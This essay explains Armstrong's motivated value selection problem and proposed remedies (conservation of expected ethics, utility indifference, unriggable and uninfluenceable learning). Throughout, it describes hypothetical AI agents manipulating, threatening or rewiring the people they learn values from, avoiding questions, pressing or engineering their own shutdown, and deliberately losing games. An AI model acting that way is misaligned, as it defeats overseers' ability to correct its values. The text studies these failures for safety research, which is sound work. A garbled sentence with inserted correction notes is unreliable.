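# The manipulation objection to Armstrong's motivated value selection

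## How an agent that learns its values can steer what it learns

Motivated value selection is a fault in artificial agents that learn their values while already acting on them. Such an agent's current values lead it to manipulate the process that will set its later ones. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) named the fault and proposed ways to avoid it. Stuart Armstrong was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He uses "value selection" for the method other writers call value learning or value loading, in which an agent acquires its values from its programmers, from other people or from its surroundings. The word "motivated" refers to the fault, though the full name can sound like that of a method.

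In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) gives the usual reason for having a machine learn its values: human values look too complex for anyone to program explicitly, so learning may be the best hope for a superintelligent machine. Armstrong adds that mistakes in hand-written values could have very bad consequences, whereas learning leaves the programmers some room for feedback and correction, much as parents have with a child. But learning values differs from learning facts, because an agent must already have some values to be motivated to learn at all. Those values affect how willingly it takes on new ones.

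Armstrong works with agents that maximise expected utility, because they are easier to analyse than agents in general. A utility function assigns every possible world a number, higher for better worlds. The agent rarely knows which world an action will bring about, so it multiplies each world's utility by the probability that the action will bring it about, then adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. When it gets new evidence, it updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis to the extent that it predicted the evidence better than the alternatives did.

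The 2015 paper covers two designs. In one, the agent holds several candidate utility functions, each with a probability of being the correct one, and evidence shifts those probabilities. (Armstrong isn't making a claim about moral truth when he uses the word "correct". He uses "moral fact" to mean whatever the agent's programming makes it treat as relevant to its morality.) His remedy for this design is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. In the other design, the agent follows a single utility function until a signal switches it to a different one, and compensating constants are supposed to leave it indifferent to the switch. The fault is easier to see in the first design, for which Armstrong gives a worked example.

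### Cake or Death

The example takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. One candidate utility function gives a point for each cake and the other gives a point for each death, and the agent assigns each function a probability of 0.5. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it may ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is right, and the answer will remove its uncertainty. There are three possible worlds: the agent asks and hears "cake", the agent asks and hears "death", or the agent does not ask. In the third world it remains uncertain, so it values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, and it causes the deaths.

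Suppose that the agent scores every future by the divided values it has at present. If it asks, there is an even chance that it will hear "cake" and bake one, which it now values at 0.5, and an even chance that it will hear "death" and cause three, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. This is the naive Cake or Death problem, and the mistake in it is fairly plain once the numbers are out. By the time the agent bakes the cake it will no longer hold the divided values by which it is now marking the cake down. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make the mistake without noticing, and the notation shows why. The correct rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

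Σ over worlds w of P(w | e, a) × [Σ over utility functions u of u(w) × P(C(u) | w)]

Here e is the evidence so far, P(w | e, a) is the probability of world w given that evidence and action a, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is the correct utility function in world w. The naive agent replaces the last term with P(C(u) | e, a), which is 0.5 in every world, whatever the programmer says there. With P(C(u) | w), a cake counts in full in the world where the programmer says "cake", and the deaths count in full in the world where the programmer says "death". Armstrong had already done this calculation in *Cake, or death!* (2012). Asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

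Even under the correct rule, the agent can have reason to steer what it learns. Suppose the same agent can predict, from what it has already observed, that the programmer would answer "cake". Asking would then lead with certainty to one cake, worth 1. Not asking would lead to three deaths, which are still worth 1.5 because the agent's values stay at 50–50 until someone answers. So it chooses to remain ignorant, which Armstrong likens to plausible deniability. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be very eager to ask (3 against 1.5), and would give up some utility to get the confirmation. Avoiding the question is the mildest form of this fault. In the original example, the same formula gives a value of 3 to somehow getting the programmer to say "death", twice the value of not asking.

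A reader of the 2012 post did not see how this sophisticated version could arise, because an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" should already have its evidence that cake is right. The reply was that an agent that never asks is in neither of the worlds where the programmer has answered. The reader accepted this but observed that it depends on what one means by a world. If a world includes what would happen under each course the agent might take, then the programmer's answer is a fact about that world whether or not anyone asks for it, and the problem seems to go away. The dispute over the whole objection later returned to this observation.

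### The objection, premise by premise

Armstrong imagines an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. If it had a reason to influence the answers, it could do so in many ways. It could choose whom to ask, and ask them when they are tired. It could also exploit how people respond to examples. Most people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, though the two cases are formally very similar. An agent that is supposed to generalise from simple cases could therefore pick the case that generalises in the direction it prefers. Armstrong's 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that the agent could choose the order in which it processes the evidence, which would be hard to detect. In the extreme case, the agent could threaten its respondents, or take over the channel through which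 it receives answers and supply them itself.

With the means and the example in hand, the objection comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent acts before its values are settled.
2. Its later values depend on inputs that its own actions can affect.
3. It can predict, at least roughly, what those effects will be.
4. By the standard it uses now, some of the values it might end up with score better than others.

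So the agent has a reason to steer the inputs towards the values that score better.

The argument shows only that the agent has a reason to steer what it learns. Steering may lose more value than it gains, or the agent may lack the power to do it. Still, three of the premises are hard to avoid. The first nearly describes the purpose of the design, since the programmers want an agent that works while they correct it. The third follows from competence, because an agent that models its surroundings well will also have expectations about whether its programmer would say yes or no to a given question. The fourth requires only that some goals be easier to achieve than others. In the sophisticated example, where the agent foresees the answer "cake", it does better by not asking if it can cause more than two deaths for each cake it could bake.

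Petersen points out that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require some further standard. In Armstrong's design, that standard is the weighted sum itself. The agent seeks a high total and is impartial about which utility function supplies it, so one answer can score better, as the fourth premise requires, even though the agent has no preference for death over cake. As a result, uncertainty about values has two effects, which Armstrong described in a 2017 post, *Learning values versus indifference*. It motivates the agent to learn more about its values and preserve the learning process, and it also motivates the agent to manipulate those values.

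### Whether a Bayesian can manage the news

The best early attack on the objection targeted its second premise. In the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*, one reader argued that the natural design has beliefs about what is really valuable. It assigns probabilities to utility functions and maximises expected utility over its moral and factual uncertainty together. Such an agent cannot distort the result by manipulating the evidence, just as a patient cannot become healthier by bribing the laboratory for a better report.

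The same reader also addressed pressure. Suppose that, in the agent's model, not wanting X causes people to say that X is bad. If the agent pressures someone into saying that X is good, it knows that the pressure is enough to explain the statement, which is then little evidence of what the person wants. On this view, manipulation doesn't improve the agent's score and loses information. The reader could not see what was unsuitable about the Bayesian approach, or why anyone would replace a well-understood method of learning with something ad hoc.

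The first reply gave the example of an agent whose rule for updating is that X is bad if and only if a human says so. Killing every human ensures that the agent never concludes that X is bad, and it may well want to avoid that conclusion. One can amend the rule to cover what humans would have said "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", but then someone has to define those words. The Bayesian answered that nearly any practical system could reason from "people would probably say X is bad" to "X is probably bad" without waiting for anyone to say it. The Bayesian added that the system didn't need a general definition of pressure, since a description of one environment free of pressure would be enough. Another participant doubted that a rudimentary model could detect how much pressure is at work, particularly when it has to model a person's mind.

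A further reply in the thread seems to me-free eyes the more damaging one, because it grants the Bayesian's logic.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "A further reply in the thread is the more damaging one, because it grants the Bayesian's logic."]

This participant said the true-values picture works only if the agent thinks its actions can't affect whatever its designers have defined as the true utility function. Defining such a function safely would be possible only at a very advanced stage of the work. The designers of a young AI can point only to an input field that the programmers control, and the AI's actions can affect both that field and what lies just behind it, such as the programmers' current intentions.

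Armstrong made the general point in *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020). Observable facts do not by themselves establish what anyone prefers, so a designer has to specify the link between the two. An agent can have a prior and update it on evidence even if that link is a bad one. Suppose someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. An agent wants to know which side will be showing in two hours, and it can visit the coin in one hour. It starts at 50–50 and updates on what it last saw. This looks like learning, but the agent can turn the coin over during its visit and so determine what it learns. The Bayesian in the 2014 thread had allowed for such cases by conceding that an agent can distort those facts "which actually depend on the news". The question is whether the values a designer manages to specify will be facts of that kind.

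Armstrong's usual example is a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child gets its morality mainly from its parents and strongly suspects that they would call the theft wrong if it asked, so it takes the cookie without asking. This is rational if the child values leaving the cookie alone at 0, stealing it when no parent has forbidden it at 1, and stealing it after a parent has forbidden it at −1. The problem is that, for this child, stealing is wrong only if a parent has said so. A commenter on the 2014 post proposed an agent that values eating cookies in universes where its creator wants it to and values abstaining in the others. That agent has no reason to avoid asking. But the commenter admitted to glossing over how to define what the creator wants, and the designer lacks that definition.

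The argument resumed in 2016 over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's reward function, which the person knows and the machine has to infer from the person's behaviour. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) argued that such a machine would face the usual pressure to manipulate, and could force the person to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that nobody would build it that way. If the machine's actions cannot affect the values, for instance because the values were fixed before its first action, then no action can shift its expectation of what they are. (Armstrong and his co-authors later called this kind of learning uninfluenceable.) Christiano thought that this held even if the machine's model of people was badly mistaken.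 A machine that wrongly believes people to be perfectly reliable about their own wishes will believe them if they say that they like death, but for the same reason it will not expect its actions to change what they say, so it has no motive to interfere. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior", he wrote.

A commenter posting as jessicata worked through a similar case with numbers. The machine assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 to them, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. It also assigns an 80% chance that a person reports their tastes correctly, drugged or not. A dose has an expected value of −1 and provides no extra information, so the machine does not give one.

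Armstrong answered with a different model, in which people always act optimally. The machine correctly predicts that a person will take more heroin if forced to take it, and will not otherwise. To reconcile this with the assumption that people act optimally, it concludes that people like heroin if some incidental event that accompanies the forced dose occurs. It would therefore treat forcing the drug on someone as good for them. Christiano objected that it was already strange to use one model to predict behaviour and another to infer preferences, since the usual approach has a single model with the preferences hidden inside it.

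I think Christiano has the better of the logic.

Armstrong accepted that if a model assumes people are perfectly reliable, influencing what they say is impossible within that model. He claimed only that the resulting behaviour resembles such influence when seen from outside the model. That is a real danger, but it comes from a wrong model of people and doesn't require a motive to steer. The objection therefore fails against an agent whose values really are fixed independently of its actions. It still applies where the designer has written a rule that turns observations directly into values, and Armstrong complained that most proposals for value learning did something like this. He said he had not seen a decent Bayesian alternative. Christiano agreed that a model linking what people say to what they want would be very difficult to specify, and was sceptical that anyone could do it. But he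 also argued that the conditions Armstrong wanted to impose on a learning agent had most of the same technical requirements and looked no easier to meet.

[Correction: "I think Christiano has the better of the logic" should read "Christiano has the better of the logic", to keep the report in the third person.]

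## Two remedies from 2015: conserving expected values and indifference to change

For his first remedy, Armstrong carried over to values a rule that a Bayesian's beliefs already obey. Suppose an agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, not-o, and the result bears on a hypothesis h. The probability it should expect to give h afterwards is

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o)
= P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

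So the expected later probability equals the present one, which is called conservation of expected evidence. The observation may move the agent's belief a long way, but the agent can't expect a shift in either direction on average, or it would have changed its belief already.

The counterpart for values is that, for every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn a great deal. In Cake or Death, asking the programmer moves the probability that cake is right from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the expectation stays at 0.5 if the two answers are equally likely. The condition rules out an agent that foresees the answer "cake" and keeps its values at 50–50 by not asking, because an agent that knows what its values would become must hold those values now.

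### A gap in the condition, and a stronger version

Conservation of expected ethics deals with pure statements about value, but not with statements that mix value and fact. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy product. It will find out before it has to choose. With its values evenly split it will make three of whichever is easy, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose that a reliable source would tell it, if asked, that the moral option is the hard one. Once it discovered which option was hard it would know what was right, and it would make one of that, worth 1. So it prefers not to ask. (If it expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, it would be desperate to ask, since the news would be worth 3.)

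Yet this agent satisfies the condition. Nothing in the set-up favours cake over death, so the expected probability of each stays at 0.5 whether the agent asks or not. What asking changes is a conditional probability: after the news, cake is certainly wrong if cake is easy and certainly right if cake is hard. Armstrong therefore required the balance to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

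If the news would make death certainly wrong in the case where death is easy, then death must already be certainly wrong in that case, even for an agent that never asks. The agent will make the hard option either way, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

An agent that met this condition, and judged its future actions by its future values, would never avoid a lesson that required no sacrifice. It would look for information about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong thought designers might want more, at least early on, and might add a positive desire to learn values. This desire would bias the agent, which might then avoid someone it expected to contradict its earlier teachers, because the conversation would make it unlearn something.

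Armstrong admitted that he had no design that met the stronger condition. One idea was to start with rough probabilities and normalise them until the equalities held, but he didn't know whether this would work in general or with extreme values. He also suspected that the condition was too strong to be useful, and that designers might have to restrict the facts it covers. His suspicion is reasonable, because one of those facts could be a full account of how the programmer would respond to every way of asking. Given that account, no action may make any difference to which utility function is correct. The agent would then have very nearly the fixed target that Christiano said any sensible designer would use. An agent that met the stronger condition would escape the objection, but the condition doesn't show how to build one. The weaker condition leaves loopholes, and Armstrong found more of them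 in 2016.

Armstrong knew of no earlier version of the stronger condition, but Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), pointed out a principle in decision theory related to the weaker one. In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed that a person should find an option as desirable now as they expect to find it later. Under this rule, a person's tastes may change, but they should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that same lunch. His Weak Desire Reflection forbids only mismatches that arise solely from updating on evidence.

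Arntzenius defended the weak principle with the case of a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you, learns something more, and can only advise you how to act. You should surely take the advice, and a better-informed future self is such a friend. But the argument relies on shared utilities, and an agent still learning its values can't assume its later self will have the same ones.

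### Compensating an agent for new values

Armstrong had no design that satisfied his conditions, so he turned to one he could write down. It grew out of an idea in *Utility indifference* (2010), where he imagined someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do so.

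To get this effect, the designer picks a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the explosives go off. The designer then shifts the utility of the worlds where they go off until its average matches that of the worlds with the same history where they don't. Armstrong proved that the AI then makes the same decisions before the event whatever the event's probability, so the designer can make detonation almost certain. The designer doesn't need to understand the rest of the utility function. Armstrong disliked the obvious alternative of making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button, because it would plant a false belief in a potential superintelligence.

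Value-change indifference applies the same trick to learning. An agent is pursuing u when a signal tells it to pursue v instead. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through, but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Here u→v means that the switch happens, and u→u means that the process blocks it. The subtracted term cancels the amount of v that the agent expects to achieve as a v-maximiser. The added term credits it with the u it could have expected had the switch failed. Both are constants by the time the agent is pursuing v, so they have no effect on its later choices.

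Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 units of u if its goal stays the same. Its programmers might switch it to an easy goal v, where it would expect to achieve 100 units, or to a hard goal w, where it would expect to achieve 1.

- If they switch it to v, it expects 100 − 100 + 10 = 10.
- If they switch it to w, it expects 1 − 1 + 10 = 10.
- If the process blocks the switch, it expects 10.

A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* asked what would stop the AI from manipulating its programmers into swapping a hard goal for an easy one with a very high score. The reply in the thread was that AI design can't always solve human problems. A better reply is that the easy goal no longer brings a higher score, as the arithmetic shows, so the objection's fourth premise fails.

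The remedy works only if the designer subtracts the right expectation. In the same post, Armstrong began with the compensation Gandhi should require to become a mass murderer, which is the difference, by Gandhi's present values, between what he would do as himself and what he would do as a murderer. A formula based on that difference fails when the new utility function is the old one minus 10. The agent would behave as before and so get no compensation, but it would resist the change because every outcome would score 10 less. If the new function were the old one plus 10, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 units of utility to bring the change about. Subtracting the agent's expected score on the new function removes both effects.

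Armstrong's theorem is that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the switch and as a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. He assumes that the agent can produce only bounded utility. Three lemmas support the theorem:

- If the agent can choose whether it will become a v-maximiser or a w-maximiser, at no cost or gain in u, it is indifferent between them. Since w could be u itself, it is also indifferent to changing at all.
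- If the agent knows that it will soon pursue v, it is indifferent among present actions that affect only how much v it will achieve. Any increase in the expected v comes straight off again.
- If the agent can gain some u now or more u by waiting, it waits, even when it knows that it will have switched to v before the larger gain becomes available. It therefore gets neither.

The last lemma shows what "pure" means here. Until the switch, the agent plans as if it will keep pursuing u forever, although it knows it won't.

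Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example where this is what the designer needs. A robot at a concert decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It loses a point if it asks a guest for identification. Humans also check one guest in a hundred at random, and the robot loses a point if they find its decision was wrong. A guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are 18 or over two times in three. The robot earns about half a point per guest if it judges by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone one. The designers can instead treat the bar work as a new reward function and apply the correction at the changeover. The robot then gains nothing, when handing out wristbands, from the extra drinks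 it could serve later, so it goes back to giving them only to guests who look old enough.

### What an indifferent agent will still do

The correction removes the motive that the objection describes, but it doesn't stop the agent from steering. Before the switch, the agent maximises the u it expects if the switch fails, and gives no weight to the values it will actually have afterwards. The first lemma's proviso, that steering neither raises nor lowers u, is therefore a strong assumption. Suppose that a careful question to the programmers would leave the agent expecting 10 units of u, while a leading question would leave it expecting 10.01 because it is quicker. The agent will ask the leading question and end up with the values that result, even though it wasn't seeking them, and they may be values nobody intended.

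Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, found a similar blindness in a close variant of the design in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their agent has one utility function for ordinary work and another for shutting down when someone presses a button, with a compensating term that equalises the two in expectation. They proved that the agent will take any action that is even slightly better for its ordinary work, however much the action damages its ability to shut down. For example, if it were writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it wouldn't make the machines obey the shutdown command if that took any extra effort. This happens because the compensating term fully offsets whatever the agent loses in the shutdown case.

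Soares and colleagues thought that Armstrong's own version escaped this failure, but Armstrong claimed less for it. He granted that his agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, that it could create subagents without that machinery, and that it would sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now. He considered the sacrifice a possibly undesirable feature of the set-up, since indifference requires it, and hoped that a small tweak might resolve the other problems. He seems right about the sacrifice, because by his second lemma the agent already doesn't care what happens to its prospects under v when u is not at stake, so the smallest gain in u decides the matter.

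The corrective term is no safer than the rest of the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke observed that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggested cancelling slightly less than all of the new expected reward, which would make the term more stable. But the agent would then benefit slightly from future values that score well, so it would have a small motive to prefer values that are easy to satisfy.

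The remedy also depends on what it means to suppose that the switch fails. The variant in *Corrigibility* conditions on nobody having pressed the button, which gives the agent an incentive to have the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose that the agent's ordinary utility function gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, then an unpressed button guarantees heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every piece of bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button for it.

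Armstrong's random blocking event avoids this trick, because an arm on the button has no effect on a quantum measurement. But it faces an objection from Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). In her model, a hidden mechanism very occasionally stops a button from going down when someone pushes it, and equally rarely pushes it down by itself. The agent cares only about these rare cases. Since nobody's push makes any difference in them, the agent has no reason to guard the button or to press it.

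However, the agent also plans for these rare cases. In some of them, people try to shut the agent down, see the button fail, and turn to other means, such as bombs. Bombs would interfere with its goal, so it prefers a plan that keeps people from using them, for example through psychological manipulation. Taylor credited this point to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The agent can't tell in advance whether the button will fail, so any manipulation beforehand will affect people in the ordinary cases too. The other problem Taylor raised was that the agent would accept bad bets, because it acts as though people's intention to press the button had nothing to do with whether the button goes down.

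Armstrong accepted the criticism. In *All the indifference designs* (2017), he wrote that the agent should compare the switch with a world where people chose not to press the button. The rare event gives it a world where they tried and failed, and people may behave very differently there. He dropped the rare event in *The best value indifference method (so far)* (2017). Instead, the designer adjusts the agent's probabilities over reward functions after each action to cancel the average shift the action causes. The agent can still learn from what it observes, and its bets are accurate. This effectively forces conservation of expected ethics, and it has the same gap. The agent may still arrange to end up with one reward function if it wins a lottery and another if it loses, as long as the average doesn't change.

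Some readers of the 2014 post had the more basic worry that an AI that doesn't mind having its values changed won't mind a saboteur changing them. Armstrong answered that the agent gets compensation only for the kinds of update its designers specify, such as certain conversations with certain people. It should resist every other change, just as an ordinary maximiser would. This answer also covers one objector's example of an AI that runs short of memory and overwrites its values with something more compressible, since that isn't an approved update. But it doesn't cover a corrupt or mistaken programmer who uses the approved channel. *Proper value learning through indifference* acknowledges that if the criteria for changing the agent's values are stupid, the agent will change them in a stupid way.

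Indifference also removes the agent's motive to learn from the programmer, which designers want to keep. In Cake or Death, the undecided agent expects 2 points if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it has a motive to ask and to keep the programmer available for questions. It can achieve 1 point after "cake" and 3 after "death", so it also has a motive to make the programmer say "death". In *Learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong compared this agent with an indifferent one, whose expected score stays the same whatever happens to its values, so it has no motive to manipulate the programmer or to learn from them.

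Armstrong considered a compromise in which adding a constant makes the two certain cases equal in value and leaves the undecided case lower. In this example, the constant is 2 points, added whenever cake is right. The agent would get 3 after either answer and 2.5 if it never asked, so it would want to hear the answer without caring which one it was. Armstrong could not get the idea to work properly. A commenter who had discussed it with him explained that what an agent can expect to achieve depends on its history as well as on the problem it started with. For example, if the oven breaks, the two answers are no longer worth the same, and the agent again has a reason to prefer "death".

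## Rigging and influence: when a learning process can be manipulated

In June 2016 Armstrong conceded that an agent can conserve expected values and still tamper with the people it learns from. He listed five things such an agent might do when its values depend on people's answers, all of which leave the expectation unchanged. It might ask casually, ask emphatically or not ask at all. It might also build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that works out what they are about to answer and rewires them to answer the opposite.

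The reversing robot manages this only if the agent thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely, because reversing the answer then leaves each at 50%. If the agent thought "cake" was 70% likely, reversing would cut that to 30% and break the condition. The randomising robot works at any odds, because the agent can set it to match them, in this case by producing "cake" 70% of the time.

The agent may also have a reason to build such a robot. In the original Cake or Death problem, a definite answer is worth more to the agent than staying undecided. A random answer is as definite as an honest one, so the agent will prefer the robot if it is any quicker than waiting for the programmer.

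A few months later, Christiano described a learning process as unbiased if its expected result stays the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong replied that this was not enough, and cited the randomising robot, an example he credited to Jessica Taylor. The robot passes Christiano's test but fails the conditional version of the rule. If people, left alone, would say "cake", then asking them makes cake certainly right, the randomising robot makes it right half the time, and the reversing robot makes it certainly wrong. Christiano's own safeguard, that the values are fixed in advance, is a stronger requirement than a steady expectation, and the 2020 paper defines the two separately.

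### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The full sequence of actions and observations is called a complete history. An environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over the possible environments and updates it by Bayes's rule. A reward function assigns a number to every complete history.

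A learning process is then any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, given a complete history h. This definition is deliberately broad, and covers even an agent that writes its own reward function on the ground and then obeys it.

After a given history, the agent's expected reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ over reward functions R of P(R | h) × R

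If one candidate reward function would give 10 and another would give 1, and each has a probability of one half, the average reward is 5.5. *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020) points out that an agent maximising half of one reward function plus half of another acts the same way whether the halves are probabilities or weights, provided it will learn nothing more that distinguishes the two functions. At the end of a history the agent has nothing more to learn, so only the average affects its choices.

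A learning process is unriggable if, from every partial history g, the sum

Σ over complete histories h of P(h | g, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. In other words, nothing the agent does can change the reward function it should expect to end up with on average. If some policy can change it, the process is riggable.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(R | μ), linking each environment μ to reward functions, such that for every complete history h

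P(R | h) = Σ over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here the environment determines which reward function is correct, or at least how likely each one is to be correct, and the agent's history is only evidence about the environment.

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable. The agent's beliefs about environments obey conservation of expected evidence, so the expected reward function is an average over environments, weighted by their current probabilities, and does not depend on the agent's policy.

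The literature doesn't use "unriggable" and "uninfluenceable" consistently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. The 2020 paper calls such a process unriggable.

Ryan Carey suggested a way to distinguish the two properties in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). He guessed that unriggability means the agent's decision has no average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceability means it has no effect in any individual case. For example, a drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects everyone who takes it. The analogy works if "effect" means a change in which reward function is correct. An uninfluenceable process still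 allows the agent to ask an honest question, even though this changes what the agent knows in each individual case.

### A child asks for career advice

The paper's running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child can ask its mother or its father, who will answer "banker" or "doctor", and that answer permanently sets the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function yields 10 and the doctor one yields 1. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about its parents.

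Suppose first that the child knows its parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor". The process is uninfluenceable because the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and the child discovers the same fact whichever parent it asks.

Now suppose that the child thinks all four pairs of answers equally likely. If it asks its mother, it has an even chance of each career, and the same goes for its father. The expected reward function is half banker and half doctor either way, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Assume that each environment does fix the probabilities of the two reward functions, and look at the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor":

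- If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", this environment and the one where both parents say "banker" are equally likely. The banker function is now certain, so its average probability across the two environments must be 1. No probability can exceed 1, so it must be 1 in each of them.
- If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", this environment and the one where both parents say "doctor" are equally likely. By the same reasoning, the doctor function must have probability 1 in each.

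The environment where the parents disagree would thus have to make both reward functions certain, which is impossible. In Carey's terms, the child's choice of parent decides its career whenever the parents disagree, but the two kinds of disagreement cancel out on average.

Finally, suppose the child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child picks its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother and get a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

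It isn't always obvious which processes are riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar. If it immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as true, it is learning properly, though perhaps from the liar. If it takes an answer as true only once it is sure which guard is truthful, the process is riggable, even though it sounds wiser. An AI that would find death easier, and is nearly sure which guard is truthful, can stop investigating if it expects the answer to be "cake". A more powerful AI could take control of the truthful guard and force the answer "death".

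### Aiming to lose at chess

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an unriggable process can still be harmful. The career example may obscure this, since the child expects 5.5 whichever parent it asks. In the game, a fair coin decides which side the agent plays. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward function that pays 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

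The chance of ending up with the white reward function is one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that has swapped will play white when it wants white not to win, and black when it wants white to win. Losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps and then tries to lose. The designers wanted it to win, so swapping reverses their instructions in every game without changing the average.

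As with the reversing robot, this depends on even odds. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, swapping would cut the chance of the white reward function from 60% to 40%, and the process would be riggable.

### How far the two properties coincide

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments and a different prior, that gives the same probability to every next observation and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. The value of a policy depends only on these two things, so the same policies are optimal under both processes.

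The theorem doesn't turn the original process into an uninfluenceable one. It matches the average reward function after each history, not the probability of each candidate, and the matching process may have very odd candidates. In the career example with four equally likely pairs of answers, one solution is:

- 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor, if both parents would say "banker"
- 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker, if both would say "doctor"
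- 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor, if they would disagree.

Suppose that the child's mother says "banker". The father is as likely to agree as to disagree, and the average of the reward functions for those two cases is exactly the banker function, as required. But when both parents favour banking, the process treats as correct a reward function that counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent asked for. Another solution uses twice the banker function when both parents favour banking, twice the doctor function when both favour medicine, and a reward of zero when they disagree. As long as the four pairs of answers stay equally likely, every solution must include a reward function that is not an ordinary mixture of the two careers.

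Sometimes the theorem also needs environments that could not exist. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then it sees both. The child now knows exactly which pair of answers it faced, so when the parents disagree, no uncertainty remains to average over. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by adding to the original four environments twelve more in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. All sixteen are equally likely, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so the child's observations keep their original probabilities.

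A similar construction for the chess game follows from the paper's definitions, though Armstrong and colleagues don't work it through. It replaces the ordinary coin with two equally likely environments in which the agent's act affects how the coin lands. In environment A, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails if the agent swaps them. In environment B, the outcomes are reversed. The agent still sees heads half the time, whatever it does. But in A it always gets the white reward function, either from heads without a swap or from tails with one, and in B it always gets the black one. The environment alone determines the reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable.

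The swap is still the agent's best move, because all the probabilities and rewards in its calculation are the same as before. So it swaps and plays to lose. Within this model, the agent has a fixed reward function that it doesn't yet know, so the swap doesn't manipulate its values. It only ensures that the agent will play the side it wants to see beaten. Uninfluenceability therefore rules out the swap only if the agent's prior treats the coin as an ordinary coin. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* had a related worry that, if people's answers can plainly be influenced, a prior under which the reward function can't be influenced may contain strange assumptions about the environment, with unsafe or wasteful results.

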